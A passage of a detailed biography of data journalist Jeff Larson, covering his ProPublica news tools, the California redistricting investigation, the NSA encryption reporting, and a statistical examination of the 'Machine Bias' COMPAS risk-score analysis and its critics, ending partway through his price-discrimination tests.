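# Jeff Larson: data journalist at ProPublica and co-founder of The Markup

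## From literature student to data editor: news applications, redistricting and the NSA documents

Jeff Larson is an American programmer and data journalist who spent most of the 2010s at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom in New York. He is best known for "Machine Bias," a 2016 investigation he wrote with colleagues about a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. By then he had shared a national award for reporting on electoral districts and spent months working with the classified files that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, took from the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2018 he co-founded The Markup, a nonprofit publication about the harms of technology, and he later worked in corporate security at Yahoo.

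ProPublica is a nonprofit that focuses on investigations, works with local newsrooms across the United States and has won nine Pulitzer Prizes, according to its staff page *Jeff Larson*. Larson started there on the team that builds news applications, which are interactive databases, maps or tools published as journalism. A typical example with his byline is Prescriber Checkup, from May 2013. ProPublica had used the Freedom of Information Act to get records from Medicare's drug program, which had never made prescribers' names public, and the application let readers find individual doctors and compare the drugs they chose. Larson later became data editor. A data editor is responsible for the numbers behind a newsroom's stories, from getting and cleaning the records to choosing a method of analysis that can withstand objections from the story's subject.

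Larson earned a degree in English language and literature from the University of California, Santa Cruz, then did editorial work at the publisher W. W. Norton and web development projects at the political magazine *The Nation*, according to *Jeff Larson*, his profile on The Org, a site that collects company organization charts. He also worked for a time as a film and video editor and was *The Nation*'s online director in 2009, according to the biography in the Robin Toner Program's *2011 Toner Prize Honorable Mention for ProPublica*.

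Larson decided to change jobs that year. In an interview for Mediabistro's *How I Broke Into Data Journalism (and How You Can Too)*, he recalled reading a *New York* magazine article about web developers at The New York Times and thinking, "wow, that's the job I want!" He already followed a few newsroom programmers, including Matt Waite, whose fact-checking site PolitiFact won a Pulitzer that year. For a project of his own, he calculated how much the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies had spent on the 2008 election, by party. He called the analysis "very simple," but it led Scott Klein, who ran ProPublica's online development, to invite him to an interview. Klein had also come from *The Nation*, and Adweek's *Gerth, Linzer Join ProPublica* identified him as the magazine's vice president for website and technology.

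Larson joined ProPublica in 2009 or 2010. Neither the Toner biography nor the Mediabistro interview gives a starting date, but he was at *The Nation* in 2009, and ProPublica's *TableFu* (2010), the documentation for a small code library with a 2010 copyright, names him as the library's maintainer.

### Tools for a newsroom

TableFu is one of the tools that ProPublica's developers wrote for tasks that recurred with every story and then released as open source. *Jeff Larson*, a profile on Source, the OpenNews site for newsroom programmers, lists eleven code entries, several of them collaborations.

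TableSetter handled the most ordinary of these chores, turning reporters' spreadsheets into readable web pages. The program takes a CSV file (a spreadsheet saved as plain text) from Google Docs or a local disk and displays it in the newsroom's own design. It uses TableFu to sort the rows, split long tables into pages and add up columns. Developers no longer had to lay out each new table by hand. RubyGems, the public repository for Ruby code, lists Larson as the only author of *table_setter* (2013).

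Timelines were a worse problem. The team had coded one by hand for a story on disability discharges. According to *TimelineSetter*, ProPublica's announcement of the tool that followed, the spacing between events was not to scale, the developers had dropped some events to keep the cards from piling up, and the labor discouraged anyone from making another. TimelineSetter reads a spreadsheet of events, calculates where each one falls and writes the finished files, which need no special server. It was first used to follow five American soldiers after a rocket attack in Iraq, with a color for each man and a sixth for the events they shared. The Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune adopted the code after its release in April 2011, according to journalism.co.uk's *ProPublica's TimelineSetter*. Source lists the tool among Larson's work, but ProPublica's announcement is written on behalf of the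 team and does not single him out.

Simple Tiles, a small map-drawing library written in C, came out of ProPublica's redistricting coverage. An online map is a grid of small square images, or tiles, and the browser fetches only the ones in view. Software has to draw those tiles from geographic data, and California alone has 700,000 census blocks, the smallest units for which the census publishes counts. ProPublica's *Introducing Simple Tiles* says the team looked at the two leading map-drawing programs and found their connections to Ruby too unstable. Simple Tiles instead uses existing libraries for the hard work of reading geographic files and producing images. When ProPublica released the Ruby version a few weeks later, it asked outside programmers who wanted to extend the library to contact Larson.

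StateFace, also on Source's list, is a typeface whose characters are the outlines of American states. In *StateFace*, Crowe (2025) was still recommending it to web designers in November 2025.

### Redistricting in California

American states redraw their electoral districts every ten years, after the census. Whoever draws the lines can gerrymander them to help a party or protect a sitting member, either by "packing" opposing voters into a few districts or by "cracking" them across many. In 2011 ProPublica paired Larson with Olga Pierce, an investigative reporter with a background in computer-assisted work, to build software to detect gerrymandering in draft maps.

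The software never did what the team wanted. Klein, who took the blame for the idea, said in Source's *ProPublica's Jeff Larson on the NSA Crypto Story* that they called their planned detector the Beautiful Machine, then discovered that gerrymandering "is not math. It's a motive." The usual geometric tests check whether a district is contiguous (all in one piece) and compact. One common measure of compactness multiplies a district's area by 4π and divides by the square of its perimeter, so a circle scores 1 and a straggling shape scores close to 0. According to Klein, Larson objected that he could draw a circular district with a perfect score and still have decided who would win it, while a lobster-shaped district might be the fairest one possible under voting-rights law. The reporters needed documents and people to find out whom a mapmaker meant to help, because a district's shape doesn't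 show that.

The first article of the series traced corporate and union funding behind groups such as Fair Districts Mass and Protect Your Vote, in states where donors could give without limit. Pierce and Larson published the best-known article, *How Democrats Fooled California's Redistricting Commission*, at ProPublica in December 2011.

The year before, California's voters had taken congressional maps away from the state legislature, by 61 percent to 39, and given them to a commission of fourteen citizens. The commission was to group "communities of interest" and relied on public testimony to identify them. It chose not to look at party registration or voting data, so it could not easily tell whether testimony reflected a neighborhood's concerns or a party's plan. ProPublica's *A Tale of Two Districts* set two versions of a map side by side. The commissioners' version showed only how far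 each district's population departed from the target, while the consultants' version showed how each line would affect Democrats.

Internal emails showed that House Democrats had prepared for this. Alexis Marks, an aide to the California delegation, warned members to "Never say anything AT ALL about redistricting." After a March 16 meeting at party offices, Marks's list of first tasks included working out how to "best organize communities of interest." Further messages told offices when the commission would discuss their districts and urged them to send allies to testify.

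Pierce and Larson's fullest example is the district of Jerry McNerney, a Democrat who had won in 2010 by a single point. Republicans wanted a district that kept San Joaquin County whole and reached south into conservative territory. In early April an unknown group called OneSanJoaquin put up a Facebook page with maps and ready-made testimony, also calling for a united county. But federal voting-rights rules protected a Latino district to the south, so a district containing the whole county could only expand west, into the Democratic suburbs of Contra Costa. The page's maps obscured this limit by making the Republican version look possible. More than a dozen people submitted the ready-made testimony, and the commission drew a united San Joaquin. By the Democrats' own analysis, McNerney would have won the new district by seven points in 2010, and an internal party memo said of the Republicans,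 "Their plan backfired." The reporters identified the author of the maps as Paul Mitchell, a consultant whom McNerney had hired, though the article does not explain how they learned it.

In Southern California, a group calling itself the Asian American Education Institute persuaded the commission to put the town of Rosemead, Representative Judy Chu's political base, into her district. Its main witness, who spoke for the region's Asian community, was a lobbyist from Sacramento, 400 miles away. Its second witness worked for Mitchell's firm. Tax filings showed that the institute had no full-time staff, and its web address belonged to a consultant on Chu's campaigns. To make room for Rosemead, the commission moved the town of South El Monte, which is 85 percent Latino, into a more affluent district across the mountains. Chu's chief of staff acknowledged that the office and the institute "did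 communicate" but denied that Chu had hired the consultant to work on redistricting or to testify.

Larson told Source that he wrote software that sorted 60,000 emails into clusters to look for duplicates, while the team went through stacks of transcripts by hand. He did not say whose emails they were, but repeated wording is a sign of pre-written testimony.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, who led the delegation, said members were within their rights to comment like any other citizens and "had no control over the process." Mitchell argued that the work had produced better maps, whoever paid for it, and said, "My only regret is that we didn't do more." The commission's chair, Stan Forbes, accepted that partisans had tried to sway it but denied that they had succeeded. Forbes said the state's Supreme Court had dismissed challenges to the maps 7–0, and asked why, if Democrats had gamed the system,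 two of their most powerful congressmen, Howard Berman and Brad Sherman, now had to run against each other. Forbes also called ProPublica "dead wrong" to write that the commission had shut down public input, since it had held 34 hearings and kept taking written comments.

In *Answering Your Questions on Our California Redistricting Story*, ProPublica conceded some points and defended the rest of its reporting. It said that not every Democrat had got what they wanted and that Republicans had tried the same thing with less organization; the reporting had begun with a Republican attempt. The commission had canceled a promised second round of draft maps and its hearings, which left the advantage with people who could get to Sacramento. Sherman's political committee had paid $15,000 to an entity registered at the home of Mitchell's mother, for purposes ProPublica could not establish. Of the district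 Sherman and Berman shared, 60 percent came from Sherman's old district and 16 percent from Berman's.

Others were harsher. *Why the ProPublica Remap Yarn Is Nonsense*, a contributor's post on HuffPost, called the article "misleading at best, dishonest at worst." The partisan blog Calitics relayed a more specific complaint from the commission's side, that reporters had interviewed the commission about its process in early November but never asked it to respond to the particular findings. That complaint is fair, because the article's headline said the commission had been fooled. A Los Angeles Times (2011) editorial accepted that Democrats had behaved cynically but found "scant evidence" that this made the process illegitimate.

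The documents establish, in the participants' own words, that there was a covert campaign. It is harder to say how much the campaign changed the map, because nobody can know what the commission would have drawn without it. As evidence of an effect, Pierce and Larson noted that outside experts had expected Democrats to gain one or two seats from redistricting, while the party's internal projection was six or seven. But the old lines came from a bipartisan deal that had created some safe Republican seats, as ProPublica itself noted, so a neutral map might also have cost Republicans seats. CalMatters' *Redistricting did help Democrats, but it was fair* (2018) reported a mathematical comparison that found the commission's maps more favorable to Democrats than the legislature's 2001 maps. That finding fits the projected gain but cannot show that the front groups caused it. sdvoice.info names Mitchell,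 the consultant, as the main author of the map in California's later Proposition 50, which asked voters to bypass the commission for a time. Mitchell took suggestions from the Democratic delegation openly, without needing a front group.

The series won the 2011 Livingston Award for national reporting, a $10,000 prize for journalists under 35. It was ProPublica's first Livingston, and Pierce and Larson shared it with Lois Beckett, who had joined them partway through. The University of Michigan's *Livingston Awards announced for young journalists* gave Larson's age as 30 and his hometown as Durango, Colorado.

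### The NSA documents

In June 2013, as newspapers began to publish Snowden's documents, Larson asked the NSA under the Freedom of Information Act whether it was collecting his metadata, the record of whom he contacted and when. The agency replied that answering would help "our adversaries." Larson wrote an article about the reply, and within weeks he was reading the agency's files.

The Guardian held the documents and had brought in The New York Times and then ProPublica. Larson told Source that he flew to London on July 4, spent two weeks there, and worked in the Times building until publication. Early hints suggested that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had some way around encryption, the mathematical scrambling that protects messages and payments. Because the files used code names for everything, Larson and the other reporters looked for the agency's internal glossaries, worked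 out what a name stood for, searched the whole collection again for that name, and copied each relevant passage into their own file. That is how he and the Guardian's Julian Borger found Bullrun, the NSA's program against encryption.

Larson wrote no software for the work on the NSA documents. The reporters used the Guardian's license for Intella, a search program sold mainly to police forensic teams. Larson said he could have spent a month and a half building a superb document sorter, "but we would have lost the story." The reporters also couldn't use open-source tools that ran on somebody else's server, because the documents had to stay on computers with no internet connection.

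Larson attributed his contribution to being able to "speak the language" of the documents, and called himself the "extra nerd." He had no real background in cryptography when he started, so he read histories and textbooks and wrote a version of RSA, a widely used cipher whose security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its two prime factors. This work wasn't published, but it let him skip the basics when he questioned cryptographers. Klein thought a reporter without that knowledge would have taken longer and missed connections. Anyone would notice a line about British analysts being "gobsmacked" by what the NSA could do, but it took an engineer to find the papers that explained why. Larson at one point told the interviewer that he "found all of the documents," but he immediately gave a more reliable account, crediting Borger with sharing the London discoveries and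 James Ball of the Guardian with one of the documents they published. He also credited the Times reporters for the prose, because his first drafts had been "techno-wow."

*The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* (Ball, Borger and colleagues, September 5, 2013) reported that the agency had bypassed or broken much of the encryption that protects commerce, banking and private communication. Its methods included supercomputers, technical tricks, court orders and quiet persuasion. Larson was the only ProPublica reporter credited. Poynter (2013) observed that ProPublica and the Times ran apparently the same text, by Larson, Nicole Perlroth and Scott Shane, while the Guardian published its own. The three newsrooms published over the objections of intelligence agencies, as NPR (2013) noted when it interviewed Larson. He considered the story to be in the public interest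 because Americans had openly debated and rejected the Clipper Chip, a government plan for encryption with built-in access for the authorities, in the 1990s, and the NSA had then sought the same access in secret.

The 2014 version of ProPublica's author page *Jeff Larson* lists the stories that followed. Eight days after the main article, he reported that the federal agency responsible for encryption standards was advising people to stop using one of its own standards. In November 2013 he reported that the agency would review all its earlier recommendations. "Spy Agencies Probe Angry Birds and Other Apps for Personal Data" (January 2014) covered the advertising data, such as a user's gender and income, that the NSA and GCHQ could collect from phone apps. "The NSA Revelations All in One Chart" (June 2014) sorted the known programs by whether they fell within the agency's stated mission of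 foreign surveillance. An article that October covered the NSA's contracts with American companies and its undercover operatives inside some of them. According to Democracy Now!'s page *Jeff Larson*, he also co-wrote "AT&T Helped U.S. Spy on Internet on a Vast Scale," a joint project with the Times. *Journalists from ProPublica and NBC discuss the state of data security* (2016) shows that he was still working on the Snowden files in March of that year.

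### Data editor and teacher

The same 2014 page gives his title as Data Editor. The 2011 Toner biography lists him as a news application developer, and Source still called him one in September 2013, so The Org overstates his time as Data Editor when it credits him with nearly a decade in the post.

The Org also lists him as an assistant professor at Columbia University who taught journalism students to analyze geographic data. The title is unconfirmed and probably incomplete. Columbia Journalism School's *Adjunct Faculty* directory lists one working reporter as an "adjunct assistant professor," a part-time rank that would suit a full-time editor at ProPublica much better than a regular professorship.

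In August 2014, Larson taught a guest class at the Lede Program, Columbia's course in data skills for journalists. mathbabe's *Jeff Larson kills it at the Lede Program* (2014) describes him taking students through Message Machine, in which ProPublica collected political messages from readers and worked backward to the rules by which Barack Obama's campaign had targeted them. The project used decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions. He then moved on to clustering emails by cosine similarity, which scores two texts as alike when words occur in them in similar proportions. He finished with a neural network that he said he had built over a lunch break. At least 90 percent of the time, it got past the "captcha" puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

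In the Mediabistro interview, he advised beginners to learn a programming language, find a dataset and report out whatever they found in it, much as he had done with the chief executives. He said he preferred data to a collection of anecdotes because a source may lie or spin the facts, but "a careful look at the data will never lead you astray." That is too strong if taken literally, as his own work on redistricting shows. The circular district he had rigged for his candidate would have scored well on a correctly calculated measure of compactness. He and Pierce asked who wanted the line there and then looked for the emails, instead of relying on such a score.

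## The "Machine Bias" analysis of criminal risk scores

Larson's best-known investigation, "Machine Bias," started a long argument over which formula for fairness was right. ProPublica published it on May 23, 2016, under the names of Larson, senior reporter Julia Angwin, researcher Surya Mattu and reporting fellow Lauren Kirchner. It was an algorithm audit, which tests a system from outside by comparing its inputs with its outputs, without access to the code.

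The system was COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its seller, Northpointe (now Equivant), kept the calculations secret. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that the scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. None is about race, but some are about whether a parent ever went to jail or how many friends take illegal drugs. Broward County, Florida, which includes Fort Lauderdale, had crowded jails and adopted the scores in 2008 to help judges decide whom to release before trial. In Wisconsin, judges also saw scores at sentencing. After seeing the scores of a man who had stolen a lawnmower, one Wisconsin judge, James Babler, rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in state prison. Babler cut the sentence to 18 months after Tim Brennan, a founder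 of Northpointe, testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing.

In 2014 the attorney general, Eric Holder, had asked the US Sentencing Commission to study whether such scores were biased, but the commission did not do the study. Researchers at Florida State University had tested COMPAS in Broward County in 2010 and found it about equally accurate for defendants of different races. They did not check whether the kinds of mistakes it made differed by race.

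### Records, matches and a table of errors

The article's statistics come from a companion paper, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The same four people wrote both, but the paper lists Larson first and Angwin last, so researchers cite it as Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016).

The team used a public-records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people Broward had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 people the county had scored before trial, the stage at which Broward mainly used the tool. Then it downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Incorrectly entered names and dates produced some false matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, the team found an error rate of 3.75 percent, plus or minus 1.8 points.

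The team defined recidivism, or reoffending, as a new offense that led to a jail booking within two years of the score, the period Northpointe's guide said the score was meant to cover. The team excluded traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date and charges for older crimes, but counted many minor offenses. Because the measure relies on arrests, it counts a person who committed a crime without getting caught as not having reoffended.

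Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated everything from 5 up as "higher risk," since the company's guide told agencies that medium and high scores both attract more interest from supervisors. For the 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants in the two-year data, the results were:

| | Black, scored 1–4 | Black, scored 5–10 | White, scored 1–4 | White, scored 5–10 |
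|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| Reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

The investigation's main finding was that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as higher risk more often than white defendants. It gave higher-risk scores to 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 44.9 percent, and to 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, a rate of 23.5 percent. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders scored as low risk, was 28.0 percent for black defendants and 47.7 percent for white defendants.

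The columns, by contrast, show that 1,369 of the 2,174 black defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended, or 63 percent, compared with 505 of 854 white defendants, or 59 percent. This percentage is the positive predictive value (PPV). By this measure, a higher-risk score meant nearly the same thing for both groups, and if anything slightly understated the risk of black defendants. ProPublica published these figures too, and its article acknowledged that the tool was wrong about equally often for both races, though "in very different ways."

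The article also called the score for violent crime "remarkably unreliable," because only 20 percent of the people it flagged went on to commit a violent offense. That is a fair warning to a judge who reads the score as a forecast about one person. But only about 11 percent of everyone in that table committed a violent offense, so the score carried some information.

### What "45 percent more likely" means

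Black defendants in Broward had more prior arrests on average, so a gap in scores might reflect only their records. To check, the team ran a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor shifts the odds of an outcome while the other factors stay fixed. The outcome was a score of 5 or more, and the factors were race, age group, sex, number of prior offenses, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person later reoffended.

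The model's baseline is a white man aged 25 to 45 who was charged with a felony, had no prior offenses and did not reoffend. The model's constant of −1.526 gives him a 17.9 percent chance of a higher-risk score. For an otherwise identical black man, the model adds 0.477 to the constant, which raises the chance to 25.9 percent. The ratio of the two chances, 1.45, is the source of the article's statement that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score.

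The 45 percent figure is specific to this pair of men. If both had five prior offenses, the same coefficients would give the white man about a 45 percent chance of getting the higher score and the black man about 57 percent, making the black man 26 percent more likely to get it. The article, however, applied the original 45 percent figure to black defendants in general. The model also could not show that COMPAS penalized race itself, because the team had the county's scores but not the questionnaire answers behind them, and it sorted age into three broad groups. The gap might come from something in the answers or from COMPAS using age more precisely.

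In March 2018, Larson posted a short script under his GitHub username, thejefflarson (2018), that reruns this regression with exact ages and tries the same conversion from odds to a percentage. A sign error in the conversion gives the reference defendant a "chance" above 7, when it should lie between 0 and 1. The published 2016 figures do not have this problem.

### Northpointe's objections

Northpointe replied in July 2016 with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that ProPublica had counted the wrong errors. Judges know a defendant's score but can't know who will reoffend, so the company thought the useful measure was how often people with a given COMPAS score reoffend. That rate was about the same across races. Northpointe called the unequal false positive rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently.

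Larson and Angwin replied in two parts, one for general readers and one for specialists. Northpointe had complained that grouping medium scores with high ones inflated the false positives. Their reply on this point was well supported. When the team counted only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates fell to 16 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white ones, and the ratio between them rose from about two to three. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Chouldechova (2017) also found substantial gaps at the higher cutoff. ProPublica conceded that four of 10,985 defendants in one dataset had overlapping time periods, but said that removing them changed nothing.

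Larson and Angwin's reply on base rates was weaker. Northpointe said ProPublica had ignored the difference between the groups' base rates, the share of each group that reoffends regardless of score. Larson and Angwin answered that their regression had adjusted for this difference by including later reoffending. But whether someone reoffended is only a crude measure of how likely he was to reoffend. Two men may both stay out of trouble even though one was much more likely to be arrested, and a working risk score should rate them differently.

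ProPublica also cited likelihood ratios, which compare how often reoffenders and non-reoffenders get a higher score. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants, so a higher score was stronger evidence that a white defendant would reoffend than that a black defendant would. That was a good point, but ProPublica wrongly concluded from it that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than black defendants with higher scores. In its own table, 59 percent of the white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 percent of the black defendants.

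The reply for general readers contains a similar slip. ProPublica wrote that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified," against 23 percent of white ones, but those figures are shares of the defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 37 percent of black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants did not reoffend, so the error rate that the sentence describes was slightly higher for white defendants.

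That September, the criminal-justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp criticized the analysis in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They applied the usual standard from educational and psychological testing by checking whether the same score predicted the same outcome in each group. They found that 29 percent of white and 35 percent of black defendants in the low category were rearrested, compared with 53 and 56 percent in the medium category and 73 and 75 percent in the high one. They also objected that the team had drawn a conclusion from a result with a p-value of 0.0578, which misses even the customary threshold of 0.05, in a sample of more than 10,000. This criticism was fair, because the methodology paper called the result "almost statistically significant" and still concluded from it that the score performed differently by race.

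They also objected that ProPublica should not have tested the recidivism scale on defendants awaiting trial, because Northpointe had developed it for people on probation and parole. That objection seems to me better directed at Broward County, which was using the scale on those defendants.

### Abe Gong's question

Larson also defended the analysis to individual readers. On August 3, 2016, Abe Gong (abegong 2016) posted his own analysis of the data on GitHub, and Larson replied three days later. He explained that agencies act on thresholds, so the important thing is who scores above them, and that 805 black defendants in Broward had done so without reoffending. He also pointed out that Gong had used the violent-crime score to predict crime in general. Gong thanked him, switched to the correct column and reported that the gap in his chart had narrowed.

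Gong then asked whether Larson was claiming that COMPAS was statistically biased, meaning that its predictions were systematically off for black defendants, or that it was unfair in some other sense. Larson replied, "You should take a closer look at our published articles." In the last message of the thread, Gong said he had read them all more than once and wrote, "you've never once defined exactly what you mean by 'bias.'"

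The subheading of "Machine Bias" said the software was "biased against blacks." On the podcast Data Stories, in the episode *Machine Bias with Jeff Larson*, Larson accepted that the test was equally calibrated for the two races and said that this was "great for a criminal justice agency." For a person trying to clean up his life, he said, what mattered was the direction of the mistakes. He argued that criminal law presumes innocence to avoid false positives. He was less hostile to algorithms than the headline suggests. He had expected COMPAS to be good at its job and considered an algorithm easier to audit than a judge. He also thought judges were probably more biased, though he said he had no facts to back that up.

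### Why both sides' figures can be right

Chouldechova precisely defined the competing standards of fairness. A score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. Northpointe used predictive parity, which requires the share of people above the cutoff who reoffend (the positive predictive value, or PPV) to be equal across groups. ProPublica used error rate balance, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. A fourth standard, statistical parity, requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, and Chouldechova thought it was hard to justify for predicting crime.

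One equation connects these quantities. With p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Suppose that a tool has a PPV of 0.60 and a false negative rate of 0.35 for everyone. Black defendants in ProPublica's data had a base rate of 51.4 percent. In a group of 1,000 people with that base rate, 514 reoffend and the tool correctly flags 334 of them. Since those 334 must make up 60 percent of everyone it flags, it also flags about 223 people who do not reoffend, or 46 percent of the 486 non-reoffenders. In a second group of 1,000, with the white base rate of 39.4 percent, the same calculation gives 171 wrongly flagged people out of 606 non-reoffenders, or 28 percent.

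So a tool that performs equally well for both groups on two measures still has an 18-point gap on the third. The actual gap in Broward was 21 points. No tool can have both predictive parity and error rate balance unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

The equation doesn't settle which standard a court should prefer. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one," and showed that unequal error rates do the most direct harm where a high score brings a harsher penalty. If a high score leads to drug treatment instead, a false positive may benefit the defendant. Broward used the scores to decide on release, which favors ProPublica's standard. However, the county judge who handled most of those hearings told Angwin and colleagues that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. The base rates are also questionable because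 they count arrests. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, a tool can predict arrests equally well for both races and still exaggerate the difference in their behavior.

Larson and Angwin reported this result in December 2016. Four groups of researchers had reached it independently, several of them using ProPublica's data, and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg said his group had first hoped to find a fix. The article, which another magazine republished as *Racial Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable*, explained the conflict correctly. But its framing favored ProPublica, because calling unequal error rates "bias" assumes that error rates are the test of bias. Northpointe could have used the same mathematics to say that equalizing the error rates would inevitably make the scores mean different things for different races.

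The article also described a possible remedy, in which Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. This raised the PPV for black defendants from 63 to 69 percent, while the PPV for white defendants stayed at 59 percent. Angwin and Larson did not mention that the change would also give more black reoffenders low scores. With a false positive rate of 23.5 percent and a PPV of 69 percent, Chouldechova's equation implies that about half of black reoffenders would get a low score, up from 28 percent. Broward officials said they had changed nothing in response to either the investigation or the research.

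### The 998 extra reoffenders

ProPublica put its records and code online as *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, and they became a standard dataset for research on algorithmic fairness. Nobody publicly identified a serious mistake in them until three years later, when the economist Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by the date of their scores. ProPublica's criminal records stopped on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014, could have a full two years of follow-up. The team had correctly dropped such people if they had not reoffended but kept those who had, which left 998 reoffenders in the data who should not have been there.

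Without the extra reoffenders, the overall base rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent, with a drop from 51 to 43 percent for black defendants and from 39 to 30 percent for white defendants. The PPV falls from 63 to 55 percent for black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for white defendants, so COMPAS was worse at predicting who would reoffend than either side had thought. The false positive rates do not change, because they count only people who did not reoffend. The false negative rates hardly change, because the extra reoffenders had scores similar to those of the other reoffenders.

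The investigation's main finding therefore still holds, but one of its supporting arguments does not. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica said that COMPAS underestimated white defendants' risk, because it put 35 percent of them in the higher-risk group and 39 percent reoffended. Barenstein's corrected figures imply that it put about 32 percent in that group and 30 percent reoffended. The correction widens the gap for black defendants, of whom roughly 57 percent were rated higher-risk and 43 percent reoffended.

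Northpointe and Flores's group both used the same files without noticing the problem. Because ProPublica had published everything, an outsider could find it and work out how much it mattered.

### Reanalyses in 2026, and the credit

Researchers are still using the Broward records. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, applied methods meant to separate causes from correlations and concluded that race itself raises the risk scores. They also found that common prediction models amplify the racial bias already in the data, and that correcting for it need not make predictions worse, because rearrest is a distorted measure of crime. These findings support ProPublica's general conclusion. But they call the Broward records COMPAS's training data. ProPublica assembled the records from scores that the finished tool had already produced, so COMPAS's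 bias can't have come from them.

Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, estimated how much of the variation in rearrest is associated with age, race and sex under an assumed causal model. On their scale, age accounted for 0.128, race for 0.050 and sex for 0.034, and race mattered most among defendants over 45. Because they studied rearrests rather than COMPAS scores, their result is not evidence for or against bias in the tool. It does show why how analysts account for age matters so much when they try to isolate the effect of race.

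In 2017 the series was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting, which went to the Panama Papers, an international investigation of offshore tax havens. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page lists Angwin, Larson, Mattu, Kirchner and the engagement editor Terry Parris Jr. It cites work on criminal justice, online shopping and social media, so the honor was for more than the COMPAS analysis.

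Larson did a large share of that analysis, though the bylines don't show who wrote which part. He was the newsroom's data editor and the first author of the methodology paper, and he defended the statistics publicly on GitHub and on Data Stories, where he said the story had taken about a year. He therefore shares responsibility for the mistake with the 998 reoffenders, but the published record doesn't show which team member made it.

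## Tests of prices, advertising and security with Julia Angwin and Surya Mattu

Julia Angwin and Surya Mattu, two of Larson's co-authors on "Machine Bias", also worked with him on tests of prices and network security. Angwin had led a team of reporters and programmers at The Wall Street Journal before she joined ProPublica in 2014. Mattu, an artist and programmer who had been an engineer at Bell Labs, was a fellow at ProPublica in 2015.

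Angwin told Schmidt (2018), in *Watch out, algorithms*, that in most newsrooms a reporter forms a theory from anecdotes and then orders data from the data desk "like it's a hamburger." If the numbers don't fit the theory, the reporter and the desk fight about it, and often there are no numbers. She and Larson instead worked together from the beginning, first on what to ask and then on how to get the data. They often had to collect it themselves, because companies had no reason to hand it over. The team consisted of the two of them, a half-time programmer and an occasional researcher. Angwin called them amateurs in statistics and said they asked outside experts for advice on each investigation. Nieman Lab's *Former ProPublica journalists are launching a newsroom* (2018) placed Larson on "the programming side" of much of her work.

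In October 2014, ProPublica published Larson's article about a hidden code that Verizon attached to its customers' web traffic. Twitter was using the code to track people, and opting out was very hard. He later reported for ProPublica that Verizon was combining the code with AOL's advertising network to match people's browsing with details of their offline lives.

### A tutoring price that changed with the ZIP code

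The Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, asked visitors to its website for a ZIP code before quoting a price for online SAT tutoring. In 2015, Christian Haigh, a Harvard undergraduate, noticed that the price depended on the ZIP code while he was looking for price discrimination for a class called "Data Science to Save the World." Vafa, Haigh and colleagues collected quotes for 32,989 ZIP codes for *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service* (2015). They found three prices for the cheapest package, from $2,760 to $3,240, and higher prices in richer areas.

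Larson's team asked whether the prices also differed by race. They improved the students' scraper, a program that enters ZIP codes and saves the quotes, and ran it in July and August. In *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, Larson, Mattu and Angwin focused on the most expensive package, which cost between $6,600 and $8,400. They matched its prices to census figures for 26,892 areas that approximate ZIP codes. Asians were 1.8 times as likely as other people to live where the company quoted one of the higher prices.

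To check whether the gap arose only because Asians lived in richer places, the team divided the areas at the national median household income, $53,046. The ratio was 1.4 in the richer areas and 2.2 in the poorer ones, so income could not explain the whole gap. One ZIP code in Flushing, Queens, was 70.5 percent Asian and had a median income of $41,884, yet customers there got the highest price.

The team described some of these results too loosely. ProPublica's news article, *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review*, applied the 1.8 figure "regardless of income," although the ratio varied considerably with income. The paper reported that people in high-income areas were twice as likely to get a higher price as people in "low-income areas." But its cutoff was $73,632, one standard deviation above the average, so the "low-income" group included most middle-income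 places.

A company can produce a gap like this without knowing anyone's ethnicity, by charging more in places where Asians are more likely to live. For example, in a country of 1,000 people, 50 of them Asian, an expensive region might have 300 residents, 26 of them Asian. Then 52 percent of Asians would face the higher price, compared with 29 percent of everyone else, a ratio of 1.8. The Princeton Review charged its highest price, $8,400, throughout the New York area and $7,200, one step above its lowest, in much of California.

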